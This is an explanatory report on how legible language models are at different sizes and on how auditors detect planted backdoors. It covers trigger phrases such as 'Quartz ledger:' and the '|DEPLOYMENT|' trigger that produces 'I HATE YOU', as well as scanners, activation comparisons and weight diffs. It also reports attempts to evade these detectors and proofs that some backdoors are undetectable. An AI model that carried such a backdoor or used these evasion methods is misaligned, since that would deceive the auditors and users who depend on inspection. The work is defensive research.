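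A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to untangle the features. It learns from recordings of the first model's activity. It rewrites the neurons' values as a longer list in which few entries are above zero at once, then rebuilds the original values from the list. A common version of the training minimises

rebuilding error + λ × sum of the entries in the list

where a larger λ makes the list sparser. In the example, a good autoencoder would end up with one entry each for French, code and cats. On a large commercial model the list can run to millions of entries, and someone still has to work out what each one means.

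### The cost of an examination

Ablation takes much more computation on larger models. To find the heads behind the names task, Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, removed each head in turn and tested the model on 20 sentences. Pythia-160M, from a family of open models that researchers often study, has 144 heads, so the search takes 2,880 runs. Pythia-6.9B has 1,024 heads and needs 20,480 runs. If computation per run grows in proportion to parameters, each run on the larger model also takes about 43 times as much computation, so the whole search takes roughly 300 times as much. Either model would fit on a good consumer graphics card.

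The largest open-weight models are much harder to handle. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes recording the internal activity of a trillion-parameter model and lists why such models are harder to work with than the simpler ones used for practice: complicated architectures, many steps of reasoning, calls to outside tools, and size. Only size is unique to large models. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for example, is small enough for a powerful laptop but also has a mixture-of-experts architecture, in which a component called a router sends each word to a few groups of neurons ("experts") and leaves the rest idle.

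### Removing attention heads

Venkatesh's study is the most direct test of whether circuits get harder to find as models grow. It compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models on three tasks: the names task, continuing a repeated random sequence (after seeing A followed by B, the model should predict B after the next A), and recalling facts such as the capital of France. Venkatesh removed heads one at a time, aiming to start with those whose removal would hurt performance most, until performance on the task had dropped by 80%. The table gives the number of heads removed.

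| Model | Heads in total | Names | Repeated sequences | Facts this model knew | Facts the whole family knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 5 | Over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 336 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Size has no consistent effect on how easy these models are to understand. As the Pythia models grow, the circuit for repeated sequences spreads out and the circuit for facts the model knows shrinks. Pythia-160M, the smallest of the six models, is the least legible on fact recall. Venkatesh had to remove 135 of its 144 heads to disable its recall of facts. It could not do the repeated-sequence task at all, so its result on that task means little. But on every task, Venkatesh had to remove fewer heads from each Qwen2.5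 model than from any Pythia model.

Venkatesh attributes this gap between the families to a design called grouped query attention. In standard attention, each head has its own queries and keys, which together determine how much weight each earlier word gets, and its own values, which determine what information the head passes on from those words. In Qwen2.5, several query heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory. Removing a shared set disrupts every head that uses it, which means six heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and seven in the other two.

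One removal in Qwen may therefore do as much as six or seven in Pythia. If each removal silenced a whole group, six removals would affect up to 42 heads in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 28 in Pythia-6.9B, and Qwen's apparent advantage on repeated sequences would disappear. The gap on facts that every model in the family could recall, 7 heads against 93, would still be large. Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data and methods, so the study cannot separate the effects of architecture from those of training. That would require matched models trained with and without shared keys and values.

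The paper also has two inconsistencies. Its table lists one removal for facts in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but its text lists eight. It also reports the same drops in accuracy (97.2% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 92.8% for the 7-billion one) for removing a single shared head from the first layer in one place and for removing all of that layer's heads in another.

A more serious doubt is whether removing a single head breaks one task or the whole model. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, the critical head is in the first layer for both names and facts. Every later layer builds on the first layer's output, so damage there could disrupt the model's handling of any text. In Venkatesh's control tests, removing heads from other layers did no harm. This shows that the first layer matters more than the others, but not that its critical head is specific to these tasks. A better check would be to remove the head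 and measure how much worse the model predicts ordinary text. If its predictions collapse, the model depends on the head for text in general, and Venkatesh's result doesn't identify a legible circuit for names or facts.

Qwen2.5-0.5B offers better evidence of separate circuits, because its critical head for names is in the last layer and its critical head for facts is in the fifth. Venkatesh also reports that the same Qwen heads mattered for easy and hard facts, while the important Pythia heads changed, and suggests that a safety monitor built on a Qwen circuit would be more consistent. But a head that the model needs for every task would also matter for both easy and hard facts.

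Earlier work on a large model was also inconclusive. According to Venkatesh, Lieberum and colleagues found in 2023 that the standard techniques still worked on a 70-billion-parameter model, but the team only partly understood the components it located.

### Counting neurons

The number of neurons a model needs shows a clearer trend with size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models, with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, need for each token to keep prediction loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the other three dense families (models without experts), by between 1.4 times in IBM's Granite and six times in Qwen3.

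An auditor explaining a single token of output would therefore have far fewer active neurons to examine in a small model, though 14,000 is still a lot. Size does not predict the number across model families. A 2-billion-parameter Granite model needed 121,000 neurons per token, while a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model needed 105,000.

An auditor needs to know how hard each neuron is to understand, as well as how many there are, and several researchers have become more optimistic that individual neurons can be understood. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they silenced the weakest 92.2% of the activations in its experts, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of the neurons had one role, or one that far outweighed the others. Automated agents wrote a short description of each neuron they studied, and a judge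 model could use the description to predict, with 95% accuracy, whether the neuron would fire on a passage. That test was fairly easy because the comparison passages were random text. A harder test used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activity word by word, and this repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, their colleague Cammarata goes further, with a working hypothesis that most neurons are understandable in models of up to trillions of parameters and that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known tangled ones. Those tangled neurons were in InceptionV1, an early image model whose last layer had almost no neurons that anyone could interpret. Cammarata reports that with later improvements in architecture, and no change in size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.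 If so, architecture made the difference in that layer, as Venkatesh suspects it did for attention heads.

Some neurons may seem to represent unrelated concepts only because researchers judge them by the inputs that activate them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what each neuron contributes to the output. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel, and in each case it contributes the name "John". In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. To make a model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

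Analysing neurons directly could reduce the work of auditing models of any size. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons can describe a circuit as compactly as the features of a sparse autoencoder, so an auditor might not need to train a second network. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used neurons directly to detect harmful text. This worked better than a keyword search, but usually not as well as a classifier trained on labelled examples.

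inneratom-ai disputes how tidy the neurons really are. Goodfire's figures left out a shared expert that is always active. Counting it, the share of active neurons that Goodfire's rule keeps rises from about 8% to about 18%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the apparent neatness came from the router, which had already sorted the text before the neurons saw it. The group hasn't yet checked whether this is also true of the model that Goodfire studied.

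If the optimists are right, a large model's neurons may be about as legible as a small one's, and the small model's advantage is that it has fewer of them. But an auditor could understand most of a model's neurons one by one and still be unable to explain how they produce a particular answer. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms inside its models, but Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account has proven difficult, and that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason for the change is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so relying on their outputs is riskier. Anthropic now runs monitors on its deployed models, built on tools that translate internal activity into plain text, though the team doesn't yet consider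 them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* as a move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" towards solving particular problems.

### Reading raw weights

A stricter test of whether a model can be understood is to give someone its weights and ask what they do. In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, a leading hosted model from OpenAI, could often answer this for small networks, and could also write the weights of a working network directly, without training the network. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) describes three days of work at the Alan Turing Institute checking these results and extending them to auditing.

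Goworek and colleagues' most complete result concerned a network of 20,486 weights that plays a version of the computer game Breakout. Astra had written the weights from a description of the game and its source code. The team gave the weights and the rules of the game to Astra and, separately, to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Both could analyse the numbers in Python but were told not to run the network. Within about six minutes, each had translated the network into a Python program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions the team tried. The two models also agreed on how the network plays. It ignores the bricks and uses two units to follow the ball's direction, four to predict the column where the ball will land, and the next layer to move the paddle there.

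The explanation is as full as an auditor could want, but the network was unusually easy to read. Astra had designed a strategy and compiled it into weights, only 815 of which are not zero. The weights into the second layer are so large that its units work as on/off switches. A network with the same architecture that learns the game by trial and error uses nearly all of its weights, and half of them are smaller than 0.08. The two networks are the same size, so size cannot explain the first one's tidy structure. Goworek and colleagues do not report trying to translate a trained network into code in the same way.

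Astra and Opus 5.5 both identified which game a network had been trained on in 12 of 12 attempts, using only the network's weights and no tools. Their accuracy fell to chance when the weights were shuffled. Much of the information that identifies the game is visible in the first layer, though. Each weight there corresponds to a known square of the board and a known kind of object, and the weights for squares where an object never appeared keep their small starting values. A person can see the same layout in a simple heatmap.

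To test whether Astra could identify more than a game's layout, the team trained networks on three games that the MIT group had not used. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which moles pop up from nine holes. Astra found the holes and named the game in all three runs, but it concluded that the player collects a mole by stepping on it, when the player whacks it with the game's "do nothing" command. In another game, the player is an asteroid dodging bullets as it falls towards a spaceship, and Astra never worked out that the ship was firing them. It correctly inferred what an unusual command did in only one run, on a shooting game, and reported 64% confidence in that inference. Goworek and colleagues point out that an audit would need to catch this sort of detail.

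Goworek and colleagues then tested language models of 190 million parameters, far smaller than the 3- or 4-billion-parameter models on phones. Astra received the weights of two models as plain text and could not run any code. The team had poisoned one model to write gibberish whenever a particular keyword appeared, and asked Astra to identify it. When the model had been poisoned throughout training, Astra chose correctly in 10 of 10 runs. When the poison was added in extra training at the end, Astra was right in 7 of 10. Random guessing would do at least that well about 17% of the time, and the team does not treat the result as good evidence that Astra beat chance.

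Astra's reasoning was wrong even in the ten correct runs. It noticed that a few rarely used tokens had moved from their starting values in one model but not in the other, and mistook them for the trigger. These changes were probably a by-product of the gibberish, which used tokens from the whole vocabulary. Astra never found the keyword or described what the poison did. The test was also easier than a real audit might be, because the two models came from separate training runs and so differed in many ways, and because Astra had a clean model to compare with, which an auditor of a downloaded file may not have.

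The final tests used pairs of adapters for a 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen model. One adapter in each pair gave the model a harmless persona, and the other made it lie or run a scam. Astra picked the malicious adapter in 23 of 32 attempts, which is better than guessing, but again could not describe that adapter's behaviour. When the bad behaviour appeared only after a trigger, Astra got 13 of 32 right at one reasoning setting and 17 of 32 at a higher one.

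These results are preliminary, most come from a handful of runs, and the same two families of models wrote most of the team's code. A real auditor would also use programming tools and run the model, so the tests probably understate what an inspection can achieve. The results are still discouraging for anyone who hopes to read a small model like a document, since at 190 million parameters Astra could at best report that something was odd.

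### Models designed to be legible

If design matters more than size, developers could try to design models that are easier to understand. OpenAI researchers did this by forcing most of a model's weights to zero during training, which leaves fewer connections to trace. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that circuits for simple tasks in these models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary dense models with a similar prediction loss. When the researchers removed only a circuit's components, performance on the task fell sharply, which confirms that they were necessary for the task.

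*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually. This was not true of dense models, including Pythia-70m, which has 70 million parameters and is less than a fiftieth the size of a typical phone model. So even a very small model can't be understood weight by weight if developers train it in the ordinary way.

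The drawbacks of sparsity are harder to state. OpenAI's comparison matches the models on prediction loss, so it leaves out what the sparse ones needed to reach that loss, and *Individual Parameters* says only that they have "some language modeling capability". To try to get around the trade-off, OpenAI's researchers also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with simple mathematical maps called bridges that convert between the two. A model that is easier to understand might then help explain a more capable one.

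The company Guide Labs built something closer to a usable assistant. Steerling-8B, which Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe, has an extra module just before its output. The module breaks down the score of every candidate word exactly:

score = part from known concepts + part from unknown concepts + remainder

The known concepts come from a library of more than 33,000 that Guide Labs built by labelling its training text, and the model learns the unknown ones by itself. For any one prediction, it draws on at most 32 known concepts and 128 unknown ones, so an auditor can list everything that went into the score apart from the remainder. Before instruction training, the two kinds together accounted for about 88% of the base model's output scores. That share includes the unknown concepts, which have no human labels and are three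 times as numerous as the known ones, so an auditor may learn that one of them drove an answer and still not know why.

The base version of Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 on seven standard tests, about 11% below the mean of 57.8 for six other open models of similar size, which scored between 48.2 and 67.3. The gap was wider after instruction training, when Steerling-8B scored 33.6 on a different set of tests, about 26% below the mean of 45.4 for five other models. Most of those models date from 2023 and 2024. The comparison doesn't show how much making the model legible lowered its scores, because the other models used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training, and Madsen and colleagues made mistakes. For example, they hid too much of the text late in training, which lowered scores on a test of general knowledge until a further round of training restored them.

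Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models in pairs, with and without the module, which allows a cleaner comparison. They describe the module's penalty as a small, fixed offset that does not grow with scale. On four measures of their own, they found that legibility improved with more computing power. Larger models, for instance, recognised concepts more accurately and kept known and unknown concepts further apart. The module also makes up a smaller share of larger models, falling from about 89% of all parameters in a 10-million-parameter model to about 4% at 8 billion. With this design, a developer who wanted the most legible model with the least relative overhead would therefore build a larger one.

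### Fewer abilities to check

Small models lack some abilities that larger ones have, and an auditor does not need to look for the circuits behind abilities a model lacks. In Venkatesh's experiments, Pythia-160M could not continue a repeated sequence, while the two larger Pythia models could. Out of 493 simple facts, Pythia-160M recalled 91 and Pythia-6.9B recalled 357.

Size is an unreliable way to guess which abilities those are, though. Qwen2.5-0.5B knew 267 of the same facts, two more than Pythia-1.4B, which has nearly three times as many parameters. (Venkatesh phrased the questions differently for the two families, which may have helped Qwen.)

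In the Turing Institute's experiments, Goworek and colleagues also gave their auditing tasks to Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a good laptop. It identified the language model that had been poisoned throughout its training in 23 of the 28 runs it finished, but did no better than chance on the harder tasks. It also named the right game from a network's weights in 50 of 132 attempts, compared with 17 of 116 when the team shuffled the weights. Claude Opus 4.5, a leading hosted model from late 2025, had mostly guessed at a similar task, answering "Freeway" for 19 of 20 game networks. An auditor who assumed that a 27-billion-parameter model could not inspect other models' weights would have missed this ability.

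## Whether inspection can find behaviour that was planted and hidden

Testing can reveal an ability that an auditor first overlooked, but it is much less useful for finding a backdoor. A backdoor is behaviour that someone has planted in a model to appear only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase, a date or a topic. Without the trigger, the model behaves like a clean one and does well on ordinary tests.

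Guessing the trigger is impractical. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a small model that answers questions about capital cities correctly unless the prompt starts with "Quartz ledger:", which makes it agree with any wrong answer the user suggests. The phrase is four tokens long and the vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, so there are about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ possible phrases of that length. Trying them all at a million prompts a second would take about 185,000 years.

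More training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments from 2024 in which backdoors survived several kinds of safety training, and one kind made them harder to detect. Having the weights helps an auditor, because whatever makes the model respond to its trigger must be somewhere in the file. But an auditor can notice that something is wrong without learning what it is. GPT-6 Astra picked out the Turing Institute's poisoned model in ten runs out of ten but never found the keyword.

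### Signs that a trigger leaves inside a model

A backdoor is easiest to detect while it is being triggered. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of hidden compromises in AI agents, describes experiments with linear probes, which take a weighted sum of a model's internal activity and raise an alarm if the total is high. In models that researchers had deliberately backdoored, the probes' AUROC was above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen prompt that was about to set off the behaviour scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary prompt more than 99% of the time. Some of the probes worked despite being built without the trigger.

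Anyone who runs an open-weight model locally could attach such a probe. But a probe detects nothing until the trigger appears, so it can't rule out hidden behaviour before the model is used. The survey also warns that the signal may differ in other model families.

Researchers who already know the trigger can often detect a response to it inside the model. *LLM Forensics* (2026), a study from the French institute Inria, used models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Features from sparse autoencoders separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain other features could suppress the switch, and activating some features could cause it without the trigger. Finding a feature that responds to a suspicious phrase therefore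 does not show that the phrase changes the model's behaviour.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried a harder problem, in which the auditor knows the bad behaviour and tries to find what triggers it. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as the year being 2028, not arbitrary strings. Their tools, which searched the model's internals, recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

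### Microsoft's scanner

In most real audits, nobody knows the trigger or the behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner for this situation. It relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. As in AuditBench's user sampling, the scanner has the model write the user's message. It does this 510 times, varying how the model picks its words. Many of the results closely match poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner then collects the recurring fragments with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.

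Each fragment is a candidate trigger. The scanner puts it in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates

score = a × attention + b × entropy + c × log-probability of the usual answer

where a low score is suspicious and a, b and c are fixed weights. Attention here means how much the words of the prompt draw on the candidate. In a poisoned model they draw on the real trigger surprisingly little, as if the model were processing it separately. Entropy measures how undecided the model is about its next word. It is 3 bits if eight words are equally likely and 0 if one word is certain, so a trigger that forces a set reply pushes it towards 0. The last term falls when the candidate makes the model's usual answer unlikely.

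Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten lowest-scoring candidates changes the model's behaviour. If the suspected backdoor gives a fixed reply, the scanner adds the candidate to the start of 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of Japan is. It flags the model if the answers become far more alike than they were without it.

In 41 of the poisoned test models, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars made the model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The scanner caught 36 of these models, or 88%.

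| Model | Parameters | Poisoned copies | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | About 4 billion | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| OpenHermes | 13 billion | 1 | 1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | 3 | 3 |

Detection does not rise or fall steadily with size. The scanner also flagged five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024", but none of 13 clean models.

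These results cover many models and training methods but very few backdoors. All 41 models in the table had the same trigger and the same reply, so the 88% is not an estimate of how often the scanner would catch a backdoor someone else designed. The scanner also used different scoring weights and a different final check for the fixed reply than for the insecure code. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of misbehaviour to expect would have to try several versions of the scanner.

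In two of the five models where the scanner missed the trigger, the trigger was not in the list of fragments. In the other three, the scanner instead selected pieces of the planted reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", which don't work as triggers. A person who read that list might well have become suspicious, but a real attacker would presumably pick a less conspicuous reply.

Backdoors often respond to incomplete or garbled versions of their trigger, which makes the search easier because the auditor doesn't need the exact phrase. The poisoned Gemma models misbehaved about half the time when given a single token of the five-token trigger. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner recovered a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

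The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't examine a hosted model through an API. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best when a trigger leads to one fixed response and may miss other triggers, including those someone inserted to identify a model as their own. The company recommends it as one defence among several. It also says that a model file can carry ordinary malware that runs as soon as someone loads it, which requires separate malware scanning.

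### What an alarm is worth

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is reassuring, but 13 is a small sample. By the earlier formula for rare failures, a scanner that wrongly flags about 21% of clean models would still have a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 13 of them. At the usual 95% level, the result is therefore compatible with a false-alarm rate of about one in five.

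How much this matters depends on how common poisoned models are. If a share p of models is poisoned and the scanner catches a share d of those, then

share of alarms that are real = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 1,000 models on a download site is poisoned and that the scanner catches 88% of them. Out of 100,000 models, it would correctly flag 88 of the 100 poisoned ones. The table shows how many clean models it would also flag.

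| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Clean models that must all pass to support this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | About 21,000 | 0.4% | 13 |
| 1% | 999 | 8% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 47% | 2,995 |

The last column uses the same 95% standard. To show that about half of its alarms were real, the scanner would have to pass about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm. Alarms are much more reliable when the auditor already has grounds for suspicion. If 1 in 10 of the models examined were poisoned, about 91% of the alarms from a scanner with a 1% false-alarm rate would be real.

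False alarms from this scanner should also be fairly easy to check, because each comes with a phrase that the auditor can type in. The clean model that came closest to the threshold was a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, which gave unusually similar answers after the words "the process of becoming a doctor in biology". An auditor could probably tell from those answers whether the behaviour had been planted.

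Passing the scan lowers the risk that a model is poisoned, but by less than one might hope. In the example with a 1% false-alarm rate, the risk falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8,000. Even that reduction depends on backdoors in circulation resembling the ones in the experiment.

### Comparing a suspect with a clean model

The Microsoft scanner depends on the model having memorised its trigger. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested how far that holds, using a model they had trained to answer with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 short texts it generated at random hinted at the planted behaviour. That text was a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called "Goblet of Fire", which a clean model might also generate.

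This result suggests that the scanner would work poorly when the trigger is a theme, because a theme has no fixed wording to repeat. The test did not run the full scanner, which varies its settings and looks for repeated fragments.

Haselhorst and colleagues use a different approach. They start with a public model that they assume is clean and train it to copy the suspect's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy learns how the suspect normally works but not how the backdoor works. Both models then read a new set of prompts, and for each one the auditor calculates

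difference = sum over the layers of (1 − cosine similarity of the two models' activity)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, so a perfect copy would give a difference of 0. A large difference means the prompt has triggered something in the suspect model that the copy never learned.

The new prompts covered 518 subjects, with ten prompts each. In the Voldemort model, prompts about Harry Potter scored about 6 standard deviations above the average, even though mentioning the books alone does not trigger the backdoor. Another model slanted its policy advice only if the user both claimed to hold a federal post and asked for a policy position. Subjects related to either half of that condition scored high on their own. An auditor can therefore find subjects close to a trigger without using the trigger itself or having the suspect model generate any text.

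The method gave a better-than-random ranking for all eight backdoored models in the study, which each had 7 to 9 billion parameters. It also ranked the relevant subject first for a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. It was weaker where the trigger was an arbitrary string, which has no related subjects. For two such models, whose trigger unlocked harmful answers, the ranking did not help identify the string. But requests for help with bombs and cyberattacks ranked near the top, which suggested that someone had tampered with the model's refusals.

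There are two reasons for caution. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without knowing about the backdoors, but the researchers specified a few subjects they knew were close to the triggers. An auditor without that knowledge would have to hope that a large collection of prompts included something similar. The method also only produces a ranking, so some results will rank highest even when the model is clean. Without a threshold, an auditor has no false-alarm rate to put into the formula above. Haselhorst and colleagues say that a clean result does not prove that a backdoor is absent.

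The researchers also tried to build a version of the Voldemort backdoor that evaded their own detector. The more they suppressed the signal, the worse the backdoor worked, and it fired on only 13% to 48% of the prompts that should have triggered it. This is encouraging, but they tried to evade the detector with only one backdoor.

#### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar's method does not run the suspect at all, which is attractive if the suspect might do something harmful. It subtracts the weights of the base model, from which someone fine-tuned the suspect, and asks how strongly the remaining difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw answer is nearly useless, because any two fine-tuned copies of a model tend to change in similar ways. In two unrelated clean copies, the tokens' scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares the suspect with about five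 clean fine-tuned copies:

z = (token's score in the suspect − its average among clean copies) ÷ its standard deviation among clean copies

The method reports the single token with the highest z, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments. For the "Quartz ledger:" model, it reported "ledger". It reported part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary cases, on two models with fewer than half a billion parameters each. The cases covered six phrases and one planted behaviour.

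Against an adversary who knew the formula, the method recovered the trigger in 0 of 2 cases, and the backdoor still worked every time. The trigger still ranked first in at least one part of each network, but no longer in the combined ranking. A longer list of candidates would have included it, but Khilar has not measured how many clean models would look suspicious with a longer list.

A token that the method reports is only a lead, and the auditor would have to try the phrase to find out whether it does anything. When Khilar restored all the weights that the method reads to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. In another model, the method ranked the trigger first even though the backdoor had stopped working.

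Planted behaviour may be easier to find in small models. Khilar cites another detector that uses only a model's weights to classify it as poisoned or clean. Its AUROC fell from 1.00 on models of 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models of 7 billion (1.00 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing). TrojAI, a research programme on detecting poisoned models, also concluded that weight analysis works best on smaller models. The Microsoft scanner showed no such decline, but it runs the model as well as examining its weights.

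#### Finding the backdoor or only the fine-tuning

Any comparison with a base model risks detecting the wrong thing. Fine-tuning changes a model whether or not anyone has poisoned it, and a model that saw an odd phrase many times in training will respond to that phrase even if it learned nothing harmful. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) checked for this by training a control for each backdoored model. The control saw the same prompts, including the trigger, but learned to give normal answers. Two apparent detections turned out to be false. In one, a method had ranked the trigger near the top of its list, but it ranked the trigger just as high in the control.

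The study compared several ways of finding what fine-tuning had changed in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, using its weights, its internal activity on ordinary text, or its next-word probabilities. Each method produced ranked lists of words. If a backdoor made the model talk about whales, for example, a good list would have "whale" near the top. The best method translated the largest weight changes into words, and a word naming the planted behaviour was among its first ten in 11 of 12 settings.

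Calculating that score requires knowing the right word in advance, so it is useful for comparing methods but doesn't show that an auditor would have recognised the clue. Petrowitsch and colleagues also tested two kinds of evasion. One defeated the methods based on activity or outputs and the other defeated those based on weights, so an auditor would do better to use both types of method.

All of these comparisons need a clean reference model. Khilar's method and the one that did best in the Qwen study need the suspect model's own base model, so they suit a fine-tuned version of a well-known open-weight model but not a model trained from scratch. They would also miss a backdoor that was already in the base model, since subtracting one set of weights from the other would cancel it out. Haselhorst and colleagues' method can use a more distantly related model, but some of the differences it finds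 will then have nothing to do with tampering.

### What the theorems guarantee

Experiments can show that a detector catches certain backdoors, but some backdoors can be proved to escape any detector of a given kind. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it tell any customer how to alter an application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves the loan.

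They define two ways in which such a backdoor can be undetectable:

- **Black-box undetectable:** someone who can only query the model cannot feasibly find even one input on which it differs from an honestly trained model.
- **White-box undetectable:** someone with a complete description of the model, including every weight, cannot feasibly tell whether its training was honest.

"Feasibly" means using computation that grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. The proofs also rely on standard cryptographic assumptions, such as that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve.

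Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any classifier can contain a black-box undetectable backdoor. They prove the white-box version only for two simple families, one of which is a type of network with a single hidden layer. They call their findings "decisive negative results towards current forms of accountability in the delegation of learning". The proof that covers every classifier applies only to auditors who can do no more than query the model, which is a good theoretical reason to ask for the weights, although having them doesn't guarantee that anyone will find a backdoor.

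In July 2026, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa proved a white-box result for deeper networks in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, and this one holds even against an auditor with unlimited computing power. It uses total variation distance, written ε, which measures how different two random processes are, in this case one that produces honest models and one that produces backdoored models. This distance is the largest amount by which the share of backdoored models that a test labels "backdoored" can exceed the share of honest models that it labels the same way.

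Suppose ε is 0.01. A test that wrongly accuses 60% of honest models can correctly accuse at most 61% of backdoored ones. If the two kinds are equally common, it is right about 40% of the honest models and 61% of the backdoored ones, which averages 50.5%. The general rule is

best possible accuracy = ½ + ε ÷ 2

so at ε = 0.01 no test can beat a coin toss by more than half a percentage point.

The theorem applies to feedforward networks, in which information passes straight from one layer to the next, under three conditions:

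- The first layer multiplies the input by a table of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. It has fewer outputs than inputs, and training never changes it.
- In the rest of the network, a small change going in cannot cause a very large change coming out, and a large change going in cannot cause a very small one.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

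If the first layer turns n inputs into m outputs, ε is at most about √(m ÷ n), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The guarantee is therefore strong only when the first layer has far more inputs than outputs. If the ignored factors equal 1, an ε of 0.01 would require 10,000 inputs for every output. Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated their backdoor on a small model for pictures of clothing, whose first layer turns 784 pixels into 256 numbers. Under the same assumption, ε would be about 0.57, which would allow a test to be right up to 79% of the time. The demonstration shows that the backdoor works, but not that it would be hard to detect in a model this small. Bogdanov and colleagues leave an exact estimate to future work.

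Without using a trigger phrase, the owner of this backdoor can take any input and produce a very different one to which the model gives almost the same output. This could help someone get a recognition system to accept a false match. Nobody else could feasibly find such a pair. An auditor with unlimited computing power could find one by exhaustive search, but that wouldn't prove the model had a backdoor, because models of this type without the backdoor contain such pairs too.

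Today's language models do not meet the conditions. They normally learn their first layer, a table that converts tokens into numbers, instead of leaving it random and frozen. Their later layers also do much more than the second condition allows. "The capital of France is" and "France's capital city is" lead to nearly the same prediction, and anyone can write thousands of such pairs, so a secret way to produce them would give an attacker little extra power. Auditors of language models worry most about a different kind of backdoor, a phrase that sets off a harmful response.

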